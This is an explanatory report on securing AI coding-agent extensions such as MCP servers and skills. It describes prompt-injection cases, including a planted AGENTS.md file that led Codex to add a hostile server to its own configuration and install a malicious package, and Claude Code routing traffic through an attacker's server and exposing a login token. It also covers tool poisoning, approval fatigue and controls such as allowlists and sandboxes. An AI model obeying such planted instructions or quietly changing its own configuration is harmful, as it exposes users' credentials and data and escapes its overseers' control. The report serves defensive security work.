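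In the other test, researchers found unregistered package and domain names in text files that companies publish for AI agents to read. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reports that such names appeared on 120 of 6,214 websites. The researchers registered some of them and published harmless packages that sent back a signal when installed. A signal came from a Fortune 500 company in under an hour, and a few dozen more followed. This is some of the strongest field-test evidence because the packages were installed inside real corporate networks.

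### A planted file that added a server

In the Deadbugz campaign, a person had to accept a change to the configuration. In a case from October 2026, a file told the agent to make the change itself. The security company Forever Security published the case on 22 October as *Markdown Is the New Executable*, according to Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026).

Forever Security's software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a malicious npm package called function-color. The instruction to install it came from AGENTS.md, a text file in the customer's Downloads folder. Developers use files with this name to give coding agents instructions about a project. According to Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026), the location matters because a website can save a file there without the user's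 permission, and the protections that apply to downloaded programs don't cover plain text.

The researchers then reproduced the attack. When they opened Codex in the folder and gave it any task, it added a server called "project tools" to its own configuration and then installed the package. This worked in more than 90% of attempts. Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier* adds that the change applied to the whole machine, so later sessions loaded the attacker's server in every folder. Most tests used a harmless substitute that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package once in an isolated virtual machine.

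Claude Code was harder to fool. The researchers wrote a different file for it, with instructions to send its traffic through a server they controlled. Claude Code did so in about half of the tests, exposing the user's login token. Nobody has reported an attacker using this second version.

On the customer's machine, the software blocked the package from installing. In the laboratory, Codex changed its configuration before trying to install the package, so the hostile server may already have been registered on the customer's machine by the time the software stepped in. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that Forever Security stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. The researchers never found out how the file got onto the machine, but assume it came from a compromised website.

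Forever Security concedes too much when it says there is nothing for OpenAI or Anthropic to patch because an agent that obeys its instruction file is working as designed. A host could still require a person's approval before an agent adds a server to the configuration for the whole machine. The instruction file may be legitimate in general, but it doesn't need to be able to connect new servers without the user's knowledge. OX Security had found the same weakness in Windsurf.

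About half of Forever Security's customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder at least occasionally. These companies bought a product for monitoring agents, so they probably use agents more than most companies do. The attack also requires Codex to trust the folder, which it does once the user has worked there.

*SANDWORM_MODE* (Raj, 2026) describes malicious npm packages from February 2026 whose names resembled those of popular packages. Once installed, they stole credentials and registered a malicious MCP server in coding assistants such as Cursor. The packages had already infected the machine, and the server gave the attacker another way to influence the agent.

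### Demonstrated, attempted and confirmed harm

These cases differ in how far the harm got. In the table, "demonstrated" means researchers made an attack work, and "attempted" means someone outside a test tried to use one against real users.

| Case | Demonstrated | Attempted | Confirmed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace submissions | Nine of 11 marketplaces accepted a harmless server | None reported | None reported |
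| AIR's test skill | Passed every scanner tried; 26,000 agents reached, by AIR's count | None reported | None reported |
| Skill takeovers | 925 skills open to takeover, by AIR's count | None reported | None reported |
| Plugin4Shell | Four agents installed code that didn't match the pin | None reported | None reported |
| Malicious skills | Not needed | Hundreds on ClawHub, more elsewhere | Recorded by the OECD; victims not counted |
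| postmark-mcp | Not needed | An update secretly copied email | Probable, since the package had users; victims not counted |
| Deadbugz | Hostile instructions appeared after three calls | 23 pull requests | None reported |
| Deprecated servers | Four serious flaws | None seen | None seen |
| Planted instruction file | Worked on Codex in over 90% of attempts | One customer's machine | Blocked before meaningful damage |

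The entry for malicious skills is based on the OECD's *Malicious AI Agent Skills Turn OpenClaw Into Malware Delivery Platform* (2026), a record in a public database of AI incidents. The record classifies the ClawHub campaign as direct harm and mentions stolen data. But an AI system wrote its summary, which relies on the security companies' findings, so the record does not independently confirm them.

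The most detailed account of a victim comes from a September 2026 report by the security company Mandiant, summarised by Trent, about an intrusion at a software provider. The attacker hijacked an active session with a coding assistant, which then recommended a poisoned Python package. The package stole access tokens and source code, and a worm spread through about 100 internal repositories. The attack didn't begin with an extension, so an organisation that vetted every MCP server and skill would still have been open to it. Related malware has added session-start hooks to Claude Code's settings, and these can remain after the user uninstalls the infected package.

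Download counts can't substitute for the missing victim counts. The 1.7 million downloads of the skills on skills.sh may include downloads by scanners, repeat installations, and versions that predate the attackers' harmful code. Even someone who installed the harmful version may not have had the credentials it searched for.

The cases are also a selected group. Glow Labs chose sessions in which something had already gone wrong, and Forever Security saw the planted file because its software was running on that machine. An attack on a user without such software would probably go unreported. These reports can't show what share of users lose something to an extension, and nobody has followed a random sample of users to find out.

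Nearly all the reports come from companies that sell protection against the danger they describe, but some of their findings have outside support. Anthropic and OpenAI changed their software after AIR's report, npm removed function-color, and Vercel and Microsoft took down the skills that Zenity Labs had found. The claims about how many agents were reached, such as AIR's figures of 26,000 and 134,000, have no such support.

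The lack of confirmed victims is only weak evidence that there are few. Someone who finds that a stranger has used their cloud key may never trace the theft to an MCP server, especially if the host didn't log the tool descriptions the model read.

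## How organisations decide which extensions may run

An organisation must choose which extensions to accept, make its employees' hosts block the rest, and detect changes to the accepted ones. Most of the evidence on how to do this is official advice and product documentation, which describe what a control does when it works as designed. These sources contain almost no information on how many harmful extensions a control has stopped or how many useful ones it has delayed.

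### Finding what is already installed

Employees have usually connected some servers before anyone writes a policy, so the first step is an inventory. The NSA advises organisations to list every deployed agent and tool with its version, patch history and known security problems. With this list, the security team can look up who has the affected version when someone discloses a flaw. The NSA also recommends regularly scanning the internal network for servers that require no login, have known flaws or never went through approval.

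A network scan would miss local servers like Ana's. The organisation has to examine the configuration files and running processes on employees' machines to find them. In an account of how it governs MCP internally, Microsoft describes combining reports from laptops with data from code repositories, editors, gateways and low-code tools. Microsoft calls this its "goal state", so at least part of it was still a plan.

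Hosts can also report which servers and tools they use. Anthropic says Claude Code can add server and tool names to the usage records it sends to a company's monitoring system. GitHub Copilot can do something similar, but the setting that exports raw server names also exports the values in tool calls, according to GitHub's *Enterprise managed settings*. Those values may include source code or secrets. The same setting also records tool descriptions, which an investigator would need after a suspected rug pull.

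Each server in the inventory also needs an owner, an employee who is accountable for it. Microsoft requires every server to have an owner, an approval record and a "contract" that lists what the server may do and which data it touches. Without an owner, a warning about the server might not reach anyone who knows what depends on it.

### Reviewing the provider, the code and the text

The NSA advises choosing projects that someone still maintains, and notes that the MCP project has archived many popular servers. Checking for maintenance would have ruled out the deprecated servers that coding agents chose from memory.

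Docker (2025) distributes MCP servers as containers, which package a program with the software it needs. Its catalogue marks each server as from a known publisher or from the community, and Docker reviews the code of both kinds. A listing in a host maker's directory is weaker evidence of security. Anthropic, for example, checks connectors against listing criteria before adding them but does not audit their security.

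The NSA recommends reviewing the code under the organisation's strictest review profile. Microsoft's reviewers compare a server with its contract and ask for a list of its software components. They reject credentials embedded in the code. They also connect to the server as a host would, save a copy of its tool descriptions and test it for tool poisoning. One connection is not enough to rule out tool poisoning, since the Deadbugz server changed its descriptions only after a client's third call.

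Skills need careful reading because the harmful part may be ordinary prose. Red Hat recommends looking for instructions that read files unrelated to the task, send data off the machine, or claim priority over the user's request. It also warns reviewers not to skim examples and setup sections, where an attacker may hide such instructions. A legitimate skill can show most of these signs. For example, a skill for deploying software may need to read cloud credentials, so the reviewer has to judge whether the skill's stated purpose explains the access.

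Reading the files in a package doesn't reveal instructions that the extension takes from somewhere else. Red Hat describes a flaw that the security company Pluto Security found in Hookify, a plugin in Anthropic's official marketplace. Hookify read rule files from the user's project folder and passed their text to the model through a trusted channel. An attacker who planted a file in a project could steer the agent of any Hookify user who opened that project. In tests on Claude Opus 4.6, all five payloads made the model leak secrets. Anthropic closed the report, saying the user had already chosen to trust the folder.

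Automated scanning can help reviewers decide what to read first, although many alerts are false. Docker has Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex review each new local server and each update. Because the code could contain instructions aimed at these agents, Docker gives them a read-only copy, no direct internet access and no access to its keys. A critical finding blocks the update, while less serious findings produce a warning or are allowed through. In December 2025, people still read all the reports, though Docker hoped to approve most updates automatically in future.

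In one of the few reported results, Docker says its agents found several real problems in servers and other software. All were logic errors with security implications, and none were malicious. Docker doesn't say how many packages it scanned or what the agents missed, so the result doesn't show how accurate they are.

### How hosts enforce an allowlist

An approval has little force unless the host checks it. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) announced general availability of such a check for the Copilot app, Copilot's command-line tool and Visual Studio Code. An administrator puts the rules in a file in one of the company's repositories, and the hosts download it. An invented example might contain:

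```json
{
  "allowedMcpServers": [
    { "serverUrl": "https://mcp.example.com/*" },
    {
      "serverCommand": [
        "npx",
        "-y",
        "@example/calendar-mcp@2.4.1"
      ]
    }
  ]
}
```

The first rule permits remote servers at one address. The second permits one local server, only if it is started with exactly this command. If Ana's company used this file, Copilot would block her filesystem server because it matches neither rule. An empty list would block everything except built-in servers, but omitting the list would permit everything.

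A second list, `deniedMcpServers`, blocks servers even if the first list allows them. When rules come from several sources, a server must satisfy every allowlist and appear on no denylist. According to GitHub's documentation, its built-in server is exempt from the denylist, and neither list covers servers that a repository defines in a custom agent profile. GitHub suggests using a firewall against these servers. An administrator can mark a list as overridable, which lets a team replace the company's list with its own.

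Claude Code has lists with the same names as Copilot's but combines them differently. By default, it merges allowlists from every settings file, including the user's own, so users can add servers that the administrator never approved. To prevent this, the administrator must also set `allowManagedMcpServersOnly`, even when copying a policy that works in Copilot.

Claude Code also offers a stricter method, which suits a company with few approved servers. A file called `managed-mcp.json` defines a fixed set of servers, and users can't add others, even through a plugin. However, connectors that the Claude desktop app supplies to its own sessions follow separate settings.

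Hosts also differ in what they do when the policy is missing or broken. Some fail closed, which means they block servers, and others fail open, which means they let them run. GitHub says its policies fail closed when a configuration is malformed or the host can't verify it. According to Amp's *MCP Registry Allowlist*, if the coding agent can't reach the organisation's list, it blocks every server it would otherwise start. Codex, by contrast, continues without the cloud-managed part of its rules if it has no valid stored copy and can't download them, according to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*. Administrators can avoid relying on the download by installing the rules on each machine.

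An MCP allowlist does not cover skills and hooks, so plugins need their own rules. Copilot can restrict installation to listed marketplaces, and OpenAI lets administrators make Codex ignore all hooks except company-managed ones. But approving a marketplace admits whatever it later offers, unless the administrator blocks individual plugins.

### What each kind of match lets through

| What the host checks | What it still lets through |
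|---|---|
| Server name | Any server to which the user gives an approved name |
| Package name | Every version of the approved package |
| Full command | New releases, if the command has no fixed version |
| Web address | Any change the provider makes behind the address |
| Digest of the package | Harm already in the approved copy, or code it downloads later |
| Digest of the tool definitions | New behaviour behind unchanged descriptions |

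Matching a server by name is the weakest check because the user chooses the name. GitHub calls name matching a convenience, and Anthropic says it "is not a security control". In Copilot, a server needs to match only one rule in a list, so adding an approved name to a list of addresses and commands could let in any server renamed to match. Claude Code prevents this by requiring every remote server to match an address once the allowlist contains an address rule, and every local server to match a command once it contains a command rule.

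Codex requires both a server's name and its identity to match. In OpenAI's example, though, a local server's identity is just a program name, without arguments. If Codex compares nothing more, a rule permitting `npx` would permit any package npx can fetch, as long as the user gave the server the approved name.

Copilot and Claude Code compare every argument of a command, which is much safer, but the protection depends on the rule the administrator writes. GitHub's example permits `@playwright/mcp@latest`, where "latest" means whichever release the publisher currently offers, so the code can change without any change to the rule.

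Exact matching works badly in a denylist. Another of GitHub's examples blocks the filesystem server when its command gives it access to the whole disk. If a user added a second folder after the first, the command would no longer match the rule. An allowlist would still stop the new command if the administrator had set one, so a denylist is best kept for exceptions.

Environment variables leave another gap. Anthropic warns that Claude Code ignores them when it matches a command, although some of them change what code a program loads. Amp blocks servers that set variables known to do this, but it approves packages by name alone, so it accepts every version of an approved package.

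Address rules can be too broad or too narrow. A wildcard may cover every server on a company's domain, including one that a customer controls. In Claude Code, a deny rule with a fully written hostname but no port covers only the standard port, so it does not block a server on another port of the same machine. Copilot converts addresses to a common form before comparing them, which stops users from evading a rule by spelling an address differently.

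A content digest is a short value computed from the content, so a changed copy gets a different digest. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004*, a design record from a small project, covers a proposal to add tool digests to MCP. The project decided to build the feature before the protocol's maintainers had ratified it. It chose to require an administrator's approval rather than accept a tool's first digest automatically, since the tool might already be harmful.

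Some companies use the allowlist to permit only a launcher, a program that starts other servers. JFrog's *Enforce MCP Usage in Claude Code with Managed Settings* describes a rule that permits JFrog's own launcher, while administrators choose the approved servers in JFrog's catalogue. The company then doesn't have to maintain a separate list in each host. But Claude Code can check only the launcher, so the company has to rely on JFrog's software to block unapproved servers.

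### Private registries

A private registry is an organisation's own catalogue of approved extensions. The NSA recommends one for internal use. Employees can find a suitable server there with its settings already filled in, so they are less likely to search the public internet for one.

A catalogue of approved extensions does not necessarily stop users from running others. GitHub's *MCP registry and allowlist controls for VS Code Stable in public preview* (2025) introduced a "Registry only" setting that checked remote servers by name and address but local ones by name alone. GitHub's *MCP private registry enforcement* now describes checks by name or identifier only, which users can bypass by editing a configuration file. GitHub therefore recommends managed settings instead, and is not prioritising development of the registry method, according to its *MCP server usage in your company*.

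The registry and the managed settings work well together if employees use the registry to find servers and the managed settings control which ones can run. The administrator then has to keep both up to date, because removing a server from the registry won't stop a host from running it if the host's allowlist still permits it.

### Signatures, provenance and pins

A digital signature lets a user check that a package came from the holder of a particular key or account and hasn't changed since. A provenance record adds details of how the publisher made the package, such as which source code and build system they used. Red Hat recommends Sigstore, a signing system that uses short-lived certificates tied to an identity and logs every signature publicly. Publishers don't keep a permanent key, so thieves have less to steal. Red Hat also points to SLSA, a framework for provenance.

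A signature proves who published an extension but not that it is safe, because a dishonest provider can also sign a harmful update. Docker makes this point with postmark-mcp, whose backdoor was a single line of code. Docker combines provenance checks with reviews of what the code does.

Docker pins each server it builds to one commit in the source code, signs the result, and refuses entries without a valid commit identifier. Commit identifiers are more reliable than branch names or tags. A branch name refers to whatever code is on the branch at the time, and someone who controls the repository can delete a tag such as "v2.4" and recreate it for different code.

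For a local package, the organisation has a copy of the code and can check it before each start. Pinning the package's version doesn't always pin its dependencies. When npx installs version 2.4.1 of a calendar server, for example, it may fetch newer versions of the libraries the server uses. Pinning a container image by its digest fixes those libraries too. Neither method covers text that the server downloads while running, and no pin helps if the host doesn't verify it, as Plugin4Shell showed.

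An organisation that uses a remote server never receives its code. The provider could publish a digest of the source, but the organisation would have no ordinary way to check that the running server was built from that source. The organisation can fix the server's address and save its tool definitions, which detects a move or a changed description but not a change in the code. To pin the code, the organisation has to obtain a copy and run the server itself.

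Saved definitions have been easier to compare since July 2026, when the Model Context Protocol stopped allowing tool lists to vary between connections. The reviewer should still use an account with an employee's permissions.

### Re-approval and revocation

A pin also holds back security fixes, so someone has to review new versions. Docker checks the source repositories every night and opens a separate request for each server that has changed. Reviewers can then read the changes since the approved commit, which is less work than rereading the whole server. But they may start approving updates out of habit, and a harmful change may then get through with a complete approval record.

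The organisation has to watch for changes in servers that it can't pin. Microsoft compares tool descriptions with the approved contract when an agent connects, and a change triggers a new review. It wants to pause only risky actions during that review, so employees could still read from a changed calendar server but not create events. This keeps work going but doesn't protect against harm from what the server reads.

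An administrator revokes an approval by removing the server from the allowlist, but hosts may not apply the change immediately. Copilot normally keeps downloaded settings for an hour. Administrators can require a fresh download whenever the host starts, but Copilot is then blocked or restricted if the download fails. Claude Code checks its lists before it loads a server and again when the user reconnects it. If the company supplied a remote server through managed settings, removing it disconnects interactive sessions once they read the change, but an automated run keeps the server until the run ends.

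Cancelling the server's token or key at the service that issued it is faster, and works even on a laptop that hasn't received the new settings. The organisation should also search for installed copies and leftover hooks, which another host might still run.

Employees need to know about the withdrawal too. Anthropic warns that Claude Code may drop a blocked server without telling the user why. An employee who assumes the server is broken may spend time trying to reinstall it or look for a substitute.

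### Official advice and Microsoft's practice

The NSA and Microsoft both recommend inventories, vetted servers and narrow permissions, but they differ on where to apply controls. The NSA prefers servers that an organisation hosts itself, particularly for private data. Microsoft recommends putting remote servers behind a gateway that can check and record calls. The NSA warns that security proxies made for MCP are still immature. An organisation with sensitive data may want both self-hosting and a gateway, because self-hosting lets it control the server's code and a gateway lets it control the traffic.

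The NSA identifies unreviewed changes after approval as a weakness, but says little in its recommendations about how to re-approve a changed server. Microsoft has a procedure for this, with owners and ways to shut a server off. However, its account mixes current practices with recommendations and measures it is "working toward", such as automatically notifying the likely owner of an unknown server.

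The Coalition for Secure AI's threat catalogue and OWASP's list of agent risks are more useful as checklists for reviewers, since neither specifies who should approve a server or how quickly. The NSA relies on OWASP's general application standard for its advice on making messages expire.

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a non-profit organisation that publishes security benchmarks, released an MCP guide on 20 April 2026. CIS (2026) announced the guide jointly with the security companies Astrix and Cequence, and says it is meant to help organisations move from small trials to agents that can reach company tools and data. CIS's older, general controls also begin with inventories of devices and software, so its approach matches the NSA's on that first step.

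Of these bodies, only Microsoft describes results from its own programme. It says that reviews are faster, there are fewer unapproved servers, and teams reuse approved servers more often. It gives no figures and sells some of the products it describes, so its claims are weak evidence that another organisation would see the same benefits.

### Supplier duties under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, places some of the work on manufacturers that supply software and connected devices commercially in the EU. From 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also inform affected users. Similar duties apply to severe incidents that affect the product's security.

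Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to design products securely, keep a list of their components and provide security updates for a stated support period. Until then, an organisation that wants a provider to do this should require it in the contract.

The Act will not cover every extension. A company that sells a plugin is probably a manufacturer under the Act, but a hobbyist who shares a free server outside any commercial activity is not. The Act covers remote processing that a manufacturer provides as a necessary part of a product, but a remote server offered as a service on its own may fall outside it. The reporting duties also do not protect against a provider who means to do harm.

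### A calendar server from request to withdrawal

Suppose Ana wants her agent to find free meeting times and asks her company to approve the calendar server in the allowlist above. The security team searches its inventory and finds that three colleagues already run the server, each with a command that doesn't specify a version. Ravi, who manages the company's calendars, agrees to be the server's owner. He records that the server should read events, contact only the calendar service and use a separate token for each employee.

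The company that runs the calendar service provides the package and still maintains it. A reviewer reads version 2.4.1 and finds that one tool can invite people from outside Ana's company, which would let a misled agent send information to a stranger. Ana only needs to find free times, so the team approves the server with read-only tokens. The reviewer also calls the tools repeatedly, checks that their descriptions stay the same, and saves a digest of them.

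The administrator then adds the exact command, including the version number, to the allowlist. The three colleagues' older commands will stop working in Copilot, so Ravi sends them the new one beforehand. The allowlist rule doesn't fix the versions of the server's libraries, so the team records that as a remaining risk. For a server with write access, the team might have required a container with a digest.

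Two months later the provider releases version 2.5.0, which adds a tool that exports contacts. Nothing changes on Ana's laptop because her command still specifies 2.4.1. The reviewer reads the differences, decides that nobody needs the export tool, and leaves the old version in place. If Ana had used the provider's remote server instead, the new tool could have appeared that day, and the team would have had to compare tool lists to notice it.

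In the sixth month the provider announces a serious flaw in every version before 2.6. Ravi cancels the tokens at once, which cuts the server off from the calendars. The administrator removes the command from the allowlist, and Copilot's hosts pick up the change over the next hour or so. The team then searches employees' machines for other copies and records why it withdrew the server. Version 2.6 goes through review as a change to a known server, so Ana should have a shorter wait than she did for the first version.

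### Whether slow approval drives staff to unapproved tools

A developer can add an unapproved server in a few minutes, so a month-long approval process gives them a strong reason not to wait. JFrog claims in *Enforce Organization-Wide MCP Policies* that without enforcement, developers take unverified servers from public repositories. This is plausible, but JFrog sells such enforcement and doesn't say how often this happens. Microsoft also gives no figures showing that quicker reviews reduced the number of unapproved servers.

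An enforced allowlist addresses part of the objection, because Ana can't ignore it in a host the company manages. But GitHub's managed settings control Copilot, and she could install a different agent that doesn't read them. Slow approval with partial enforcement may therefore be worse than either alone, since it moves the riskiest use to hosts the company can't see.

The objection is a good reason not to give every request the same review. A server that reads one calendar with a narrow token can do much less damage than one that runs commands, and a company can reasonably decide on the calendar server within a day or two. Microsoft already allows its own verified servers in Copilot Studio's developer environments but requires security, privacy and responsible AI reviews for riskier integrations. An employee who connects to an unapproved server gets a "friendly nudge" and a way to register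 it.

Faster review can also be less thorough. Red Hat argues that AI coding tools have made software easy to write, and that the work has shifted to understanding what they produce. A reviewer told to finish in a day may read only the summary of a large change. The company can save time more safely by reusing earlier reviews and offering a good set of approved servers, so that fewer employees need to request new ones.

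A company can check whether the objection applies to its own staff by recording, for each team, how long approval decisions take and how many unapproved servers each inventory finds. If unapproved servers are most common in the teams that wait longest, slow approval is probably part of the cause. The comparison works only if the inventory covers the hosts those teams use.

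## How organisations limit an approved extension

Even a careful reviewer can approve an extension that later becomes malicious, as the Deadbugz server was built to do. So an organisation also has to consider what an approved extension could access if that happened. Ana's filesystem server, for example, could access every file she can open and every website her laptop can reach.

A hostile server can use its own code to take files or misuse credentials. It can also mislead the model into misusing other tools. Most controls limit only one of these attacks, so organisations usually need several controls.

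### Containers and file limits

A container can keep a local server away from the user's files because it gives the server its own view of the machine, with only the folders the administrator chooses to include. Running the server as a separate process doesn't provide this protection by itself.

Ana's company could run the filesystem server in a container that holds only her practice folder. The container would then enforce the folder limit in her configuration, even if the server ignored it. If Ana only searches her documents, the company could also make the folder read-only. The server would receive only the environment variables the administrator passes in, so it couldn't pick up keys meant for other programs.

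The NSA recommends isolating each tool with operating system features. Windows has AppContainers for this. On Linux, AppArmor and SELinux enforce rules about which files and other resources a program may use, while seccomp restricts which system calls it can make to the kernel, the core of the operating system.

Containers usually share the machine's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel can let a hostile program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is harder to escape, but it uses more memory. The everyday problem is upkeep, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance because someone has to configure each new capability. A developer whose server keeps failing inside its container may run it outside instead.

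### Network limits

A server that can read a private file but has no network connection can't send the file anywhere by itself. The administrator can block all outgoing connections except the few that the server needs. The NSA suggests routing all outgoing traffic through a filtering proxy, a program with rules for specific web addresses and methods of access. Microsoft uses firewall rules and private connections to restrict the servers it hosts to approved destinations.

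Data can still leave through a permitted destination. A server allowed to contact a code-hosting site could upload a stolen file to the attacker's account there. A rule that permits only one exact address on the site might prevent this, but web traffic is normally encrypted, so the proxy would have to decrypt it to see more than the site's name.

With a remote server, the company controls what it sends to the provider but not what the provider does with it afterwards, so the best it can do is send less. Microsoft says its third-party servers receive only the fields a task needs, never the full conversation.

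### Short-lived credentials with narrow scope

An access token can limit which service accepts it, what its holder may do there, and for how long. Microsoft uses short-lived tokens with only the permissions a task requires. Where possible, it also ties each token to the client that requested it, so that a stolen copy won't work from another client.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) similarly recommends credentials that expire when a job is complete, with extra rights only for the subtask that needs them. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) issued this guidance jointly with the NSA and other agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, and the NSA (2026) announced it on 30 April.

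A short token lifetime limits how long a thief can use a copied token. It does little against a hostile server that Ana still uses, because her host keeps supplying new tokens. Against that server, the token's scope matters much more than its lifetime.

The service also has to check permissions each time. In one of the joint guidance's invented scenarios, a support agent checks a third-party scheduling component's access only at startup. An attacker later takes over the component, and the agent keeps relying on the stored decision while the attacker reaches customer accounts.

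Some services offer only tokens that grant broad access. A company can sometimes get around this by creating a separate account with access to one shared folder or calendar, and giving the server a token for that account.

### Permissions for individual tools

If a mail server offers one tool that reads messages and another that sends them, the host or a gateway can permit the first and block the second. At Microsoft, the software that runs the agent enforces a list of permitted tools and blocks any call the model makes to an unlisted one.

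Tool permissions control the model's calls but not the server's code. A server with a token that permits sending can send a message even if the model never calls the sending tool. The token's permissions therefore have to match the tool permissions.

Such rules are hard to write because tool names don't always make the consequences clear. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) built a proxy that uses a language model to sort MCP tools by what they do, such as spending money or deleting something. The user can then set one rule for each kind of action. On 100 tools new to the proxy, it matched human reviewers on the main action 90% of the time, but on the full set of actions only 69% of the time. The test set deliberately included difficult tools. The proxy relied on descriptions written by the tools' providers, and Yan did not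 test it against dishonest descriptions.

### Human approval and approval fatigue

The joint guidance recommends human approval for actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. It says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Microsoft's hosts ask for approval by default before an agent writes, deletes or changes settings.

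People who see many permission prompts tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest test. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused early in a session, compared with about 5% after answering 50 or more prompts.

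The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than at work. Each saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% is a comparison between different people. Anthropic also used the study to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check. Even so, with results this low, relying on a prompt as the only protection would be unwise.

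Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so a high approval rate is expected. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they do engage with questions about the overall direction of the work.

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The most common type, at 36% of developers, was access to the internet, external APIs or connected tools, which includes MCP servers.

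Even among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%), and the difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers used agents. Warning staff about the risk may therefore not be enough.

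*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports how 107 software practitioners answered questions about permissions. Of these, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. Because these are self-reports, the true shares are probably higher. Some interviewees also paid less attention when the agent ran in a sandbox. That is reasonable if the sandbox is sound, but a badly configured one can leave a user less protected than before.

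Some approval prompts don't give even an attentive user enough information to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Of those, 80 involved a user who had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved a prompt with too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what is in the script.

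Yan's experiment shows that reducing the number of approval prompts can backfire. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action. Another set rules in advance to allow, refuse or ask about each kind of action. A third left the decisions to an automated reviewer.

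| Method | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 18.0 | About 40% |
| Standing rules | 10.9 | About 60% |
| Automated review | Not compared here | About 46% |

The standing rules did worst because people rarely used them to decide anything in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved most of the unrequested actions when the prompts appeared. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead, 133 had a person's approval. A company could avoid this by blocking actions that employees never need and keeping prompts for the few that require judgement.

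Giving people something concrete to check also helps. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without scrutiny, although the survey can't show that inspecting the changes made them more cautious. Salerno and colleagues advise hosts not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the user may be tired.

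### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

An agent is much more dangerous when it has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send information out. Stanfield IT, an IT services company, calls this combination by its common name, the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of data theft, because an attacker needs private data to steal, untrusted text to instruct the agent and a way to get the data out.

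In the GitHub case that the NSA analysed, a single grant let the agent read private repositories, read text written by a stranger, and write in public.

A hostile remote server supplies two of the three conditions by itself, because its descriptions and results are untrusted text and every call to it sends information out. An agent that already has private data supplies the third. A company should therefore check what else is in the session before it adds any server, even one for weather.

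Splitting the work across sessions keeps the three apart. Suppose Ana wants to know whether a supplier's website gives the same notice period as the contract in her mailbox. One session reads the website without access to her mail and returns only the number 30. A second session, which has no web access, compares that number with the contract. Any instructions hidden on the website stay in the first session.

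Salerno and colleagues describe a framework by Kravchenko and colleagues that automates a similar split. The framework handles untrusted data in a temporary branch, checks the structured result, and discards the rest of the branch before the main agent continues.

Even with the split, the attacker can make the number wrong. The attacker's instructions also reach the second session if Ana pastes the whole web page into it or the two sessions share a memory file. A local server also has to run in a container, because otherwise its code can read her files whichever session calls it.

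The NSA recommends that a company group its tools by the sensitivity of their data, separating tools for public data, such as weather reports, from those that handle health or financial records. The joint guidance recommends separate roles for agents, such as a "Reader" that gathers information and an "Actuator" that takes actions, with strict controls on what passes between them.

### An email server turns hostile

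Suppose Ana's company approves a local email server that finds unpaid invoices. Her mailbox holds 40,000 messages, 200 of them in a folder called Invoices. Five months later, code that was in the package from the start activates on a set date.

In the first version of the story, the server has a token for the whole mailbox and runs under Ana's account with open internet access. It copies all 40,000 messages to the attacker. It requests password resets for her accounts on other services and uses the reset emails to take them over. It sends a colleague a message in her name, then adds a rule that forwards new mail to the attacker. It also reads the credentials in her other configuration files. None of this needs a tool call, so Ana sees no prompt. If the company removes the server a week later, the forwarding rule and the stolen credentials still work until someone finds and cancels them.

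In the second version, the mail service lets the company issue a one-hour token that can only read the Invoices folder. The server runs in a container without Ana's files, and the network rules allow it to connect only to the mail service.

| What the server attempts | Full mailbox access | Narrow token and restricted network |
|---|---|---|
| Copy her mail | 40,000 messages | 200 invoices, which it can't send out directly |
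| Read password resets | Succeeds | Fails, because they arrive in another folder |
| Send mail or add a forwarding rule | Succeeds | Fails, because the token is read-only |
| Read files on the laptop | Succeeds | Fails, because the container holds none of them |
| Give the agent false results | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The server could still leak the invoices through the agent by returning an invoice with an instruction to paste its text into a web search. The attack fails if the session has no other tool that sends data out, so the company should keep web search out of the session.

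The attack in the last row is the hardest to prevent. The server could change only the bank account number when it reports a supplier's invoice, and Ana might then pay the attacker. No limit on files, networks or tokens would stop this, so the company needs a check outside the agent, such as comparing the account number with the one in its payment system.

If the provider ran the server remotely, the container and network rules would not apply, and the attacker would receive all 200 invoices. The narrow token would still protect the other 39,800 messages.

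### Gateways and the credentials they hold

With a gateway, Ana's host makes one connection instead of ten. The gateway checks who she is and whether she may use the tool before forwarding the call. Microsoft's recommended setup for remote servers allows no direct calls, so that a company can apply login rules and rate limits in one place.

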